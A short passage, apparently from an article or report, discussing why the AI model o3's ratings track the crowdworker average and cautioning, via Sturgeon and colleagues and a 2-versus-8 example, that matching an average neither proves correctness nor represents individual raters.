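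One reason may be that an individual's score includes that person's harshness, tastes and momentary slips, while o3 was fairly stable, with an alpha of about 0.9 when the researchers reworded or reordered its instructions. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that crowdworkers are not a source of truth on this subject, so closeness to their average does not prove that o3 was right. It also does not show that o3 represents them. If half the raters give an answer 2 points and half give it 8, a model that gives it 5 matches the average exactly but is 3 points away from every rater.
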